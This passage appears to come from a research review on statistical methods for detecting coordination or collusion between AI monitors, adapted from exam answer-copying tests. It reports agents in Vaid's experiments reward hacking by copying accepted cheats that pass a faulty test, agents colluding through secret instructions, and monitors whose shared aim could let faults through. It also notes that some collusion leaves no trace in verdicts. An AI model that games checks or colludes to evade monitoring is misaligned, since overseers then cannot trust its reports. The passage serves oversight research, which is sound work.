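then flags that pair and every pair ranked above it. With 1,225 pairs and a rate of 5%, ten pairs with p-values of 0.0004 would all be flagged, although none would pass Bonferroni. The example pair would pass only if roughly 225 pairs had p-values as low as its own.

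Romero and colleagues applied this correction to whole exam rooms. The Colombian testing agency makes everyone in a room retake the exam if it suspects more than 60% of the students. The correction assumes that the honest pairs' results are independent. The researchers warn that poor supervision may break a related assumption by tempting several students in a room to copy at once.

Coordination could also involve more than two instances. Peng describes a method that builds groups of examinees by linking pairs with suspiciously similar answers. It can merge two groups because of a single suspicious pair, so one false alarm could connect many instances that did not coordinate. Haberman and Lee (2017), in *A Statistical Procedure for Testing Unusually Frequent Exactly Matching Responses*, consider many examinees sharing an answer key. They test whether identical answer sheets are unusually common,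 and look for sheets that closely resemble a known key. Identical sheets would be weak evidence of coordination among instances run at a low temperature, because such instances may give the same answers without any contact.

### Pairs that share an instance or an item

The 1,225 pairs are not independent evidence, because each instance belongs to 49 of them. An instance that gives the most popular answer to an item will probably match many of the other instances, and one that gives a rare answer will match few.

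*Practical Renyi Entropy Estimation from Birthday Paradox* (Skorski, 2020) shows how to calculate this dependence. Two pairs that share an instance both match only if all three instances give the same answer, which has probability Σᵥ pᵥ³. In the example, this is 0.352. If the matches were independent, the probability would be 0.54², or 0.292. The difference implies a correlation of 0.24 between the two matches. The correlation is zero only when all the options are equally likely.

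A correlation of 0.24 has a large effect when so many pairs overlap. The 1,225 pairs provide about as much information for estimating one item's match probability as 50 independent pairs would. An analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error about one-fifth of its true size. The pooled comparison therefore used 24 pairs with no instance in common.

Economists face the same problem with data on trade between pairs of countries. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) warns that outcomes for two pairs will vary together if the pairs share a member. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) studies a standard error that allows for any correlation between such pairs but assumes that pairs with no shared member are uncorrelated. An analyst could use this standard error to pool overlapping pairs of instances, if there are enough instances.

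Pairs with no instance in common may still answer the same items, which can make their scores too high or too low together. For example, an analyst might estimate an average match probability on one set of items and apply it to another. If match probabilities vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for a random set of 400 will typically be off by 0.015, or 6 matches. Adding pairs doesn't reduce this error, because every pair answers the same 400 items. The analyst can remove it by estimating the match probability of each of those items.

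The choice of items also limits how well a result generalizes to other items. Suppose contact raises the match probability by 0.6 on one item in ten and has no effect on the rest. The average increase is 0.06, but another random set of 400 items might contain more or fewer affected items. This variation adds a standard error of 0.009, which the developer cannot reduce by running more pairs.

Bonferroni remains valid when pairs overlap, but it may be stricter than necessary. A simulation can set a more exact threshold. The analyst deals each item's 50 isolated samples at random to 50 imaginary instances, one to each, then records the highest score among all 1,225 pairs. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst sets the threshold at the value that the highest score exceeded in 5% of them. Drawing samples with replacement would let two instances receive the same sample, which would bring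 back the bias from squaring frequencies.

### Other ways to build the null model

The analyst could estimate chance agreement in other ways, which differ in what they assume.

| Method | Source of chance agreement | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated isolated samples | Match probability measured on each item | Isolated instances behave like the tested pair except for contact, and matches on different items are independent |
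| Norm group | Match counts of whole isolated pairs | Isolated pairs resemble the tested pair except for contact |
| Shuffling answers between items | The respondents' own wrong answers in random order | A wrong answer to one item could equally well have been the answer to another |
| Shuffling answers between instances | All instances' answers to the same item | The instances are interchangeable |
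| Response model | Ability and option popularity | These account for all agreement without contact |

Using a norm group requires the fewest assumptions, but setting a threshold strict enough for 1,225 pairs would take about 24,500 isolated pairs. Using repeated samples requires far fewer runs, because the analyst calculates the extreme probabilities instead of observing them.

Ding shuffled answers between questions to test whether GPT-4.1 and three Claude models shared errors. The test used only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Shuffling preserved how often each model wrongly chose A, B, C or D but broke the link between its answers and the questions.

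| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Share | Share expected after shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

This null model accounts for a general preference for certain letters but not for a tempting wrong answer to a particular question. That suited Ding, who wanted to detect shared errors of any origin. Used as a test for coordination, it would flag almost any two instances of the same model that made enough mistakes. It would work even less well for open-ended mathematics problems, because a wrong answer such as 204 would almost never match an answer to a different problem.

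Shuffling can also set the expected match rate too low on multiple-choice questions. A shuffled answer may be correct for its new question, in which case it cannot match the other model's wrong answer. If a model used all four letters equally often, an unrestricted shuffle would give an expected match rate of 1/4, whereas two random wrong answers to the same question match 1/3 of the time.

For instances of the same model, shuffling answers between instances one item at a time is better because it preserves how often each answer is chosen. But shuffling never changes the total number of matches on an item, so it cannot detect coordination that raises agreement equally across all pairs. If every monitor followed the same secret rule, no pair would look unusual. Only a comparison with separate samples from isolated instances would reveal the change in the whole group.

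The quadratic assignment procedure is another permutation test, useful when some instances could communicate but the analyst did not assign contact at random. The analyst makes one table of match rates and another of which pairs had contact, then shuffles the instances' names in one of them. Shuffling whole instances instead of individual pairs preserves the dependence between pairs that share an instance. Murtuza, whose test of the wiki incident shuffled agents' names across individual edits, acknowledges that the quadratic assignment procedure would better account for this dependence. The procedure works only if the names are interchangeable. If all the policy models had contact and none of the monitors did, differences between their prompts could look like an effect of contact.

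A response model needs the least new data and can produce p-values of any size, but it doesn't account for shared weights. So it is best used only for models from different families, with isolated pairs to check its false-alarm rate.

### An experiment on what agents see of each other

Vaid's experiments used randomised contact to study reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly.

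Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited code written specially to pass the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and other code as rejected.

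The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Most used GPT-5.6-luna. In one experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record and gave each version of the record to 78 agents per model.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
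| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Because Vaid controlled the record, these differences are strong evidence that seeing the cheat caused more cheating. The effect was not universal, since in a separate experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid compared agents working on the same problem and adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons in each experiment.

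Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had a cheating neighbour after the first round, so this gap is weaker evidence than the planted records. Some problems may have led both an agent and its neighbours to cheat more. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

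An answer-copying index would probably detect the effect of the planted records, but an analyst could easily mistake that effect for communication between agents. Suppose two GPT-5.6-luna agents each see a record with one accepted cheat and never communicate. If each cheats with probability 0.96, they will make the same choice 92% of the time, compared with 51% for two agents who see no cheat. Agreement is higher in the first case because the record is a common cause of both agents' choices.

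Even one sentence in the prompt can change how often agents cheat. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and did not see that sentence, 4 cheated. If only the contact group's prompt contained such a sentence, an analyst could mistake its effect for coordination.

How the answers are categorized also matters. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so an index that counted only identical programs as matches would have missed the influence. An index based on whether each submission was honest or cheating could have found it.

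These results show influence, but not a joint aim. An agent could copy a teammate's cheat without replying to the teammate or wanting the same outcome. Vaid suggests that the label marking the cheat as accepted served as permission, and that the cheat supplied a working method. Most of the effect did not require a teammate. When the record presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

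*Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses stricter evidence to classify how collusion began between agents that review each other's work. A judge model searches their messages for an agreement to approve work, and it must be able to quote one agent proposing the agreement and the other committing to it. An agreement to reject work, or to keep following the official policy, does not count. Answer sheets contain no such exchange, so an analyst needs evidence beyond the match count to show a joint aim.

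## What a flag or a clean result shows

A flag means that a pair of monitors agreed more often than the null model allows at the chosen threshold. The probability that the pair is coordinating also depends on how common coordination is and on the test's false positive and false negative rates.

### Base rates

Suppose 1 pair in 1,000 coordinates, the test has a power of 0.6, and its false-alarm rate is 0.001. Among a million pairs, 1,000 coordinate, and the test flags 600 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 pairs that don't coordinate. So 600 of the 1,599 flagged pairs, or about 38%, are coordinating, even though every flagged pair has a p-value below 0.001.

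The table shows how this probability changes with the base rate (the share of pairs that coordinate) and the false-alarm rate, with power fixed at 0.6.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 0.0001 | False-alarm rate 0.001 | False-alarm rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 86% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 38% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38% | 6% | 0.6% |

Nobody has measured the base rate of coordination among AI monitors, so an analyst should report results for several plausible values. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, and the analyst should use the actual rate rather than the nominal one. In the earlier example, a null model that treated wrong options as equally popular flagged about 82% of ordinary unconnected pairs at a nominal rate of 0.1%. With that false-alarm rate and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 1 flagged pair in 820 would be coordinating, even if the test caught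 every coordinating pair.

The right response to a flag also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Application of Bayesian Decision Theory in Detecting Test Fraud* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2025) proposes a decision rule based on the posterior probability, which is the probability of fraud given the evidence. In the usual form of such a rule, the operator acts if the posterior probability exceeds a/(a + b), where a is the harm from acting against an innocent pair and b is the harm from ignoring a guilty one. If acting only means having someone read the pair's transcripts, b might be 20 times a, and a probability above about 5% would be enough. If it means withdrawing both models, a might be three times b, and the probability would have to exceed 75%. A probability of 38% would therefore justify reading the transcripts but not withdrawing the models.

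### Testing a detector on the right groups

The analyst estimates the test's power and false-alarm rate by trying it on pairs whose status is known. If those pairs are unlike those the operator will encounter, the posterior probability will be wrong. Mohsin and Rahman studied detectors that read models' internal activations, but most of their lessons apply equally to answer-copying indices. In their main experiment, groups of agents discussed a decision and then voted, and some members had secret instructions to push one option.

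Tests of an answer-copying index should include groups that coordinate honestly. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents a private channel and extra instructions, just like the colluders, but an honest motive. A detector they rebuilt from a published description flagged 88% of colluders and only 19% of agents with no special instructions, but it also flagged 76% of the honest coordinators. An answer-copying index could easily make the same mistake. If two monitors discuss how to interpret a vague rule, their verdicts will match more often afterwards, and an operator may want them to have that discussion. An analyst who has tested the index only on isolated pairs won't know how often it flags such monitors.

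A detector can also score well just by using the outcome. A rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 (0.5 is guessing) after the vote but detected nothing before it. An answer-copying test has a similar problem if the analyst counts a pair as coordinating only when both monitors approved a fault. Two approvals of the same output are a match by definition, so the index would seem to detect coordination when it had only found the cases the analyst selected.

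For the same reason, an evaluation should include failed attempts. In the main experiment, 412 of the 1,000 collusion attempts succeeded. An evaluation that left out the other 588 would have measured only how well a detector finds successful collusion, which may be easier to find because it leaves more traces.

A detector can score well on a measure that summarises all thresholds and still perform poorly at the threshold an analyst uses. One of Mohsin and Rahman's detectors scored 0.91 on such a measure, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 45% of collusion attempts. If 1 group in 1,000 colluded, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1% on one task gave rates of 2.5% or 4.0% on another, so an analyst who moves an index from code review to essay marking should measure the rate again.

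The data may contain no evidence of some collusion. In 57% of the attempts Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. The best detector they could build from public positions caught 5% of all attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A test that uses only approvals and rejections has even less information, and a more elaborate index cannot recover information missing from the verdicts.

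### Other explanations for a flag

Linacre (1992), in *Catching Copiers*, points out that copying is only one cause of very similar answers, so an investigator also needs non-statistical evidence. He still thinks the statistics can show that two answer sheets are too alike to have come from the process that produced everyone else's. The investigator then has to find out what process did produce them. The table lists the main candidates for AI systems.

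| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance, especially after testing many pairs | Test the same pair on new items |
| A wrong answer key or a misleading item | Check the key, and see whether unrelated models give the same answer |
| Prompts that differ from those of the isolated pairs | Run isolated pairs with the suspected pair's exact prompts |
| Different sampling settings, a shared seed or cached responses | Compare the logs and repeat the test with new seeds |
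| Shared training | Compare the pair with isolated instances that have the same weights |
| A third source that both respondents used | Compare each respondent's answers with that source |
| Honest discussion or ordinary reading of the other's work | Compare the pair with others that had the same legitimate contact |
| Coordination through messages | Read the messages, and see whether the excess disappears without them |

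Testing a flagged pair again is easy, but it only helps with false alarms caused by chance. If chance caused every false alarm in the opening example, a second flag on new items would raise the probability of coordination from 38% to over 99%. Now suppose half of the 999 false alarms came from a lasting common cause, such as a prompt that the isolated pairs did not have. The second test would again flag about 360 of the 600 coordinating pairs, but also nearly all of the 500 pairs with the common cause, so the probability would rise only to about 42%.

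WebAssign's *Using Probability to Detect Cheating* describes a human case in which a common cause of this kind misled a medical licensing board. A husband and wife whispered to each other during one part of a three-day exam, and their wrong answers often matched. The board put the odds of this much agreement at less than 1 in 10,000 and invalidated their results. Its calculation assumed that anyone who missed a question was guessing among the wrong options. But the couple had grown up and studied together in India, where some of their shared mistakes would have been correct. For example, symptoms that suggest a cold in one country may suggest tuberculosis in another.

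The couple took the case to court and won. Their statistician compared the session when they whispered with their other sessions and found no more agreement in it. This comparison works well because the couple's education was the same in every session. The comparison would have failed if they had also copied in the sessions where nobody noticed them whispering, since agreement would then have been high throughout. An analyst can make the same comparison for two AI instances by opening and closing the channel between them, provided that closing it prevents contact.

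### Likelihood ratios

A p-value measures how badly one explanation fits the data, while a likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations fit. If the evidence is ten times as probable under coordination as under shared training, it multiplies the odds of coordination relative to shared training by ten.

The same matches can be evidence for or against copying, depending on which other explanation copying is compared with. In the earlier example, two ordinary models both missed 60 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 36 of them. If models picked wrong options at random, the match probability would be 1/3. Shared training raises it to 0.60. If one of the models also copied 20% of its answers, it would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.60, or 0.68. Thirty-six matches are about 3,100 times as probable with shared training and copying together as with random picking, which looks like overwhelming evidence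 of copying. But they are 2.3 times as probable with shared training alone as with both, which is mild evidence against copying.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* applies likelihood ratios to students who copy from AI assistants. The researchers prepared questions on which assistants tended to give a particular wrong answer, then checked whether a student gave it too. For question i, let pᵢ be the probability that a copier gives that answer and qᵢ the probability that a genuine student does. Yᵢ is 1 if the student gave it and 0 otherwise. The score is

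L = Σᵢ [Yᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − Yᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ))]

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole assignment. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, giving the expected wrong answer multiplies the odds of copying by 9, and not giving it divides them by 9. A student who gives eight out of ten such answers has a ratio of 9⁸/9², or about 530,000.

That figure depends heavily on q. If genuine students had a 50% chance of giving each of those wrong answers, a match would multiply the odds by only 1.8, and a non-match would divide them by 5. The same student's ratio would be 4.4.

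The study shows the same sensitivity on a 20-question assignment built to detect copying from three assistants. Five researchers estimated how tempting each wrong answer would be to a genuine student, and the detector used the highest estimate for each question. With a power of at least 95%, the calculated false-alarm rate was at most 0.07%. If 1% of students copied, at least 93% of flags would be correct. When the researchers instead set q to 0.5 for every expected wrong answer, the false-alarm rate rose to about 2%, and the guaranteed share of correct flags fell to about 32%. These figures are calculated from a model of genuine students, so their accuracy depends on the estimates of q. For AI monitors, isolated instances can provide q directly, but p is harder to obtain because it requires knowing how a coordinating pair would behave.

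The probability that a flag is correct is also an average over strong and weak cases. For one of the three assistants, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96.5% of flags would be correct if 1% of students copied from it. But the threshold was a score of 4.3, or a likelihood ratio of about 75. At the same 1% rate, a student who only just reached the threshold would have about a 43% probability of having copied. Analysts should therefore report the likelihood ratio for each flagged pair along with the flag.

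Students who copy from the same assistant will also give similar answers to each other. If the assistant gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, two students who consult it separately will both give that answer 81% of the time. Two students who work without it, and who each have a 10% chance of giving that answer, will both give it 1% of the time. An index that compares students with each other would flag the two copiers as a pair, even if they have never met. *Fighting Fire with Fire* instead compares each student with the assistant, so its detector points to the actual source.

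A policy model and a monitor could give matching answers because both looked up the same faulty web page. An analyst who has a copy of the page can check for this by removing the items it answers. If the agreement came only from the page, it should fall to the isolated rate on the remaining items.

### What a clean result leaves open

A clean result can mean that the test missed coordination. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a power of 0.6, a pair that passes still has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of coordinating. That chance is low mostly because the base rate is low. If the operator initially put the chance of coordination at 10%, a clean result would lower it only to about 4%. The power of 0.6 also applies only to the amount and kind of coordination that the analyst simulated.

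A longer test can increase power, but no amount of data will reveal agreement that comes from an inclination the instances share through training. Suppose two instances of one model check 100 faulty outputs. In one case, each instance has a 0.3 chance of approving each fault. In the other, training has inclined the model to approve faults of this type, so the chance is 0.9. In both cases, the analyst measures chance agreement on isolated instances of the same model, as a calibrated test requires.

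| Chance of approving each fault | Matches expected from isolated pairs | Average matches in the tested pair | Faults that both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58 | 58 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

The test gives the same clean result in both cases, although nine times as many faults get past both instances in the second. The isolated instances have the inclination too, so it raises the expected and observed matches equally. If the null model left out what the instances share, the test would show an excess of matches, but it would also flag harmless similarities between them.

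Statisticians call this a failure of identification: two different states of the world produce exactly the same data, so even unlimited data could not tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a result of this kind for panels of AI judges. They write each judge's score for a response as

score = quality + the judge's offset for that prompt + the judge's error on that response

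Adding some amount h to the quality of a response and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, along with every statistic calculated from them. (In the proof, h has to average zero over the possible responses to a prompt, so that the errors still average zero too.) For example, if all the offsets are zero and three judges give a response 8, 8 and 7, its quality might be 8, with errors of 0, 0 and −1, or it might be 5, with errors of 3, 3 and 2. The scores fit both accounts equally well, and adding a hundred more judges with the same error would not help tell them apart.

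Disagreement between judges reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a common part and an independent individual part. In one panel of four, the common part has a variance of 1 and each individual part has a variance of 0.04. By Afrin and Shihab's formulas, the expected disagreement is 0.03, and the panel's average score has an error variance of 1.01. In a second panel of four, the common part is zero and each individual part has a variance of 1. The expected disagreement is 25 times as high, at 0.75, but the error variance of the average is about a quarter as high, at 0.25.

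The proof concerns numerical scores, but approvals and rejections have the same limitation. If two monitors both approve an output, their verdicts alone cannot show whether the output was sound or both monitors were wrong. Comparing separate panels doesn't solve the problem. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) points out that two independently staffed panels agree more often if they share a bias, so judging reliability by agreement between panels would make panels with a shared bias look more reliable.

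### Information from outside the answers

Afrin and Shihab's result holds only if the analyst has nothing but the judges' scores and makes no further assumptions about them. The most useful addition is a set of outputs whose quality the analyst already knows. In the example with 100 faults, knowing that all 100 outputs are faulty is enough to distinguish 9 shared misses from 81.

Arbuzov describes how to separate a judge's error into noise and bias. Suppose two monitors score the same output ten times each and average 7.8 and 7.4, while its known quality is 5. The variation among each monitor's ten scores is noise, and the monitors' biases on this output are 2.8 and 2.4. If their biases rise and fall together over many outputs, the analyst can measure how much of the bias they share.

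This assumes that the known answers are right, that the monitors treat test outputs as they would real ones, and that the known faults resemble the unknown ones. The last assumption is doubtful if the developer knows about a fault only because an earlier monitor caught it, since the set will then be missing the faults that every monitor misses.

When nobody knows the right answers, an analyst can use an outside anchor, a separate measure of quality such as a human rating or an automatic check. Afrin and Shihab show that if the analyst subtracts the anchor from each judge's score and treats the difference as error, any noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. For example, if the anchor rates a response one point too low, every judge appears to rate it one point too high.

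A second anchor can remove this effect. The analyst calculates the judges' errors relative to each anchor separately, then measures how the two sets of errors vary together. Noise that appears in only one anchor averages out. In a simulation, the method's estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true error variance of 0.625 however noisy the anchors were.

The method requires the two anchors' errors to be independent of each other and of the judges' errors, so two related language models would be poor anchors. In a real test, two models from different families gave rankings with a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Anchors may therefore be least reliable on tasks without answer keys. Real data can also be too scarce. With 80 pairs of responses to the mathematics problems, the allowance for sampling error was so large that Afrin and Shihab's guaranteed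 upper limit on the panel's error was uninformative. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, considers anchors that share the judges' bias. This could happen if the people who built the reference set liked the same confident style as the judges. Trusting one anchor can then make another look better than it is. In a simulation, one anchor's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. The usual method estimated that correlation at about zero when the second anchor, which it assumed was clean, had a correlation of 0.6.

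Sunkavalli shows that two judges and two anchors are normally enough to estimate this contamination, but only if a single common factor accounts for all their shared error. A second bias that affected only the judges, such as one from a shared prompt template, would break this assumption, and no data from the panel could distinguish it from the common factor. Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on such panels, which would rule out many sets of monitors that run on one developer's standard prompt.

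The assumption did badly when Sunkavalli tested it on real data from two panels, one of three human raters and one of six language models from six providers. Both panels failed a preliminary check of whether the statistical model fitted. Sunkavalli still calculated estimates for the language-model panel, using artificial anchors with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

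Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Only one claim in each pair can be true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Detecting this requires neither an answer key nor an anchor. The fraction of pairs on which it happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

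In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. The consistency floor is therefore 6%, while the real rate of shared error is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one of the models rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent but wrong, and only someone who knows the correct answer could distinguish this from agreement on the truth.

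Gorbett and colleagues prove that the lower bound cannot be raised without further information or assumptions. The only guaranteed upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. If that happened in 90 of the 100 pairs, the real rate could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. On three of the study's datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false. Without an answer key, the method could establish only 2% to 11%.

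The guarantee requires each pair to contain exactly one true claim. This is easy to arrange for claims about numbers but harder for the judgments monitors usually make. "This code is safe" and "this code is unsafe" are opposites only if "safe" has a precise meaning. A low floor is also weak evidence that two models share few errors, because models that have learned to answer consistently rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong. If the monitors tended to approve certain faults, this would not show up if they also consistently denied that those outputs were faulty.

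All these methods measure shared error but do not identify its cause. If two monitors both approve 81 of 100 known faults, the cause could be a blind spot, a learned aim or an exchange of messages.

### Whether agreement without contact counts as coordination

Researchers differ on whether the cause should matter. Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim, so that neither objects. Their definition covers both shared misconceptions and deliberate arrangements. Mohsin and Rahman use "collusion" more narrowly, for agents that work together towards an outcome the operator has not approved and hide it from whoever is watching.

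The argument for the broader view is that the harm can be identical. If 81 out of 100 faults get past both monitors, the software is equally unsafe whether or not the monitors exchanged messages. A definition that required contact would also exclude copies of one model that act on the same learned aim without communicating. An operator who relied on that definition might take a clean result as proof that a second monitor added an independent check.

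Those who prefer the narrower view can reply that an arrangement between monitors and a shared blind spot call for different evidence. An investigator who suspects an arrangement can look for messages and check whether agreement falls when the channel is closed. Neither test would reveal a blind spot, which shows up as a high rate of shared misses on known faults. Calling both coordination would also make the word much less informative, because nearly any two capable models share some errors, so nearly every pair would count as coordinating to some degree.

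The remedies differ too. Closing a channel can stop an exchange of messages, but it doesn't fix a shared blind spot. Adding monitors of the same kind doesn't help much either. Arbuzov calculates that if judges' biases have a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges reduce the bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would. The remedy is to use judges whose biases are less correlated, even if there are fewer of them. A learned aim might require retraining the model, and the operator would also have to check where else the model had acted on that aim.

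An operator deciding whether to rely on the monitors' approval needs to know how many faults both of them miss. The broader view is right that the cause makes no difference to that number, but the operator also needs to know the cause to decide what to change. It therefore makes sense to report the number of known faults that both monitors approve and how far that number falls when they have no contact. If it falls from 81 to 30, contact accounts for most of the problem, but if it falls only to 80, closing the channel will achieve almost nothing.

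The second result leaves open whether the monitors have a blind spot or a shared aim. One possible test is to keep the fault the same and change what approving it would achieve. A monitor that cannot see the fault should miss it about equally often whatever the consequences, while a monitor with an aim might approve it only when doing so served that aim. The test would be imperfect because describing different consequences changes the prompt, which can affect a model's answers for unrelated reasons. Monitors from unrelated models could serve as a control, since they would get the same prompts but would be less likely to have the same aim.
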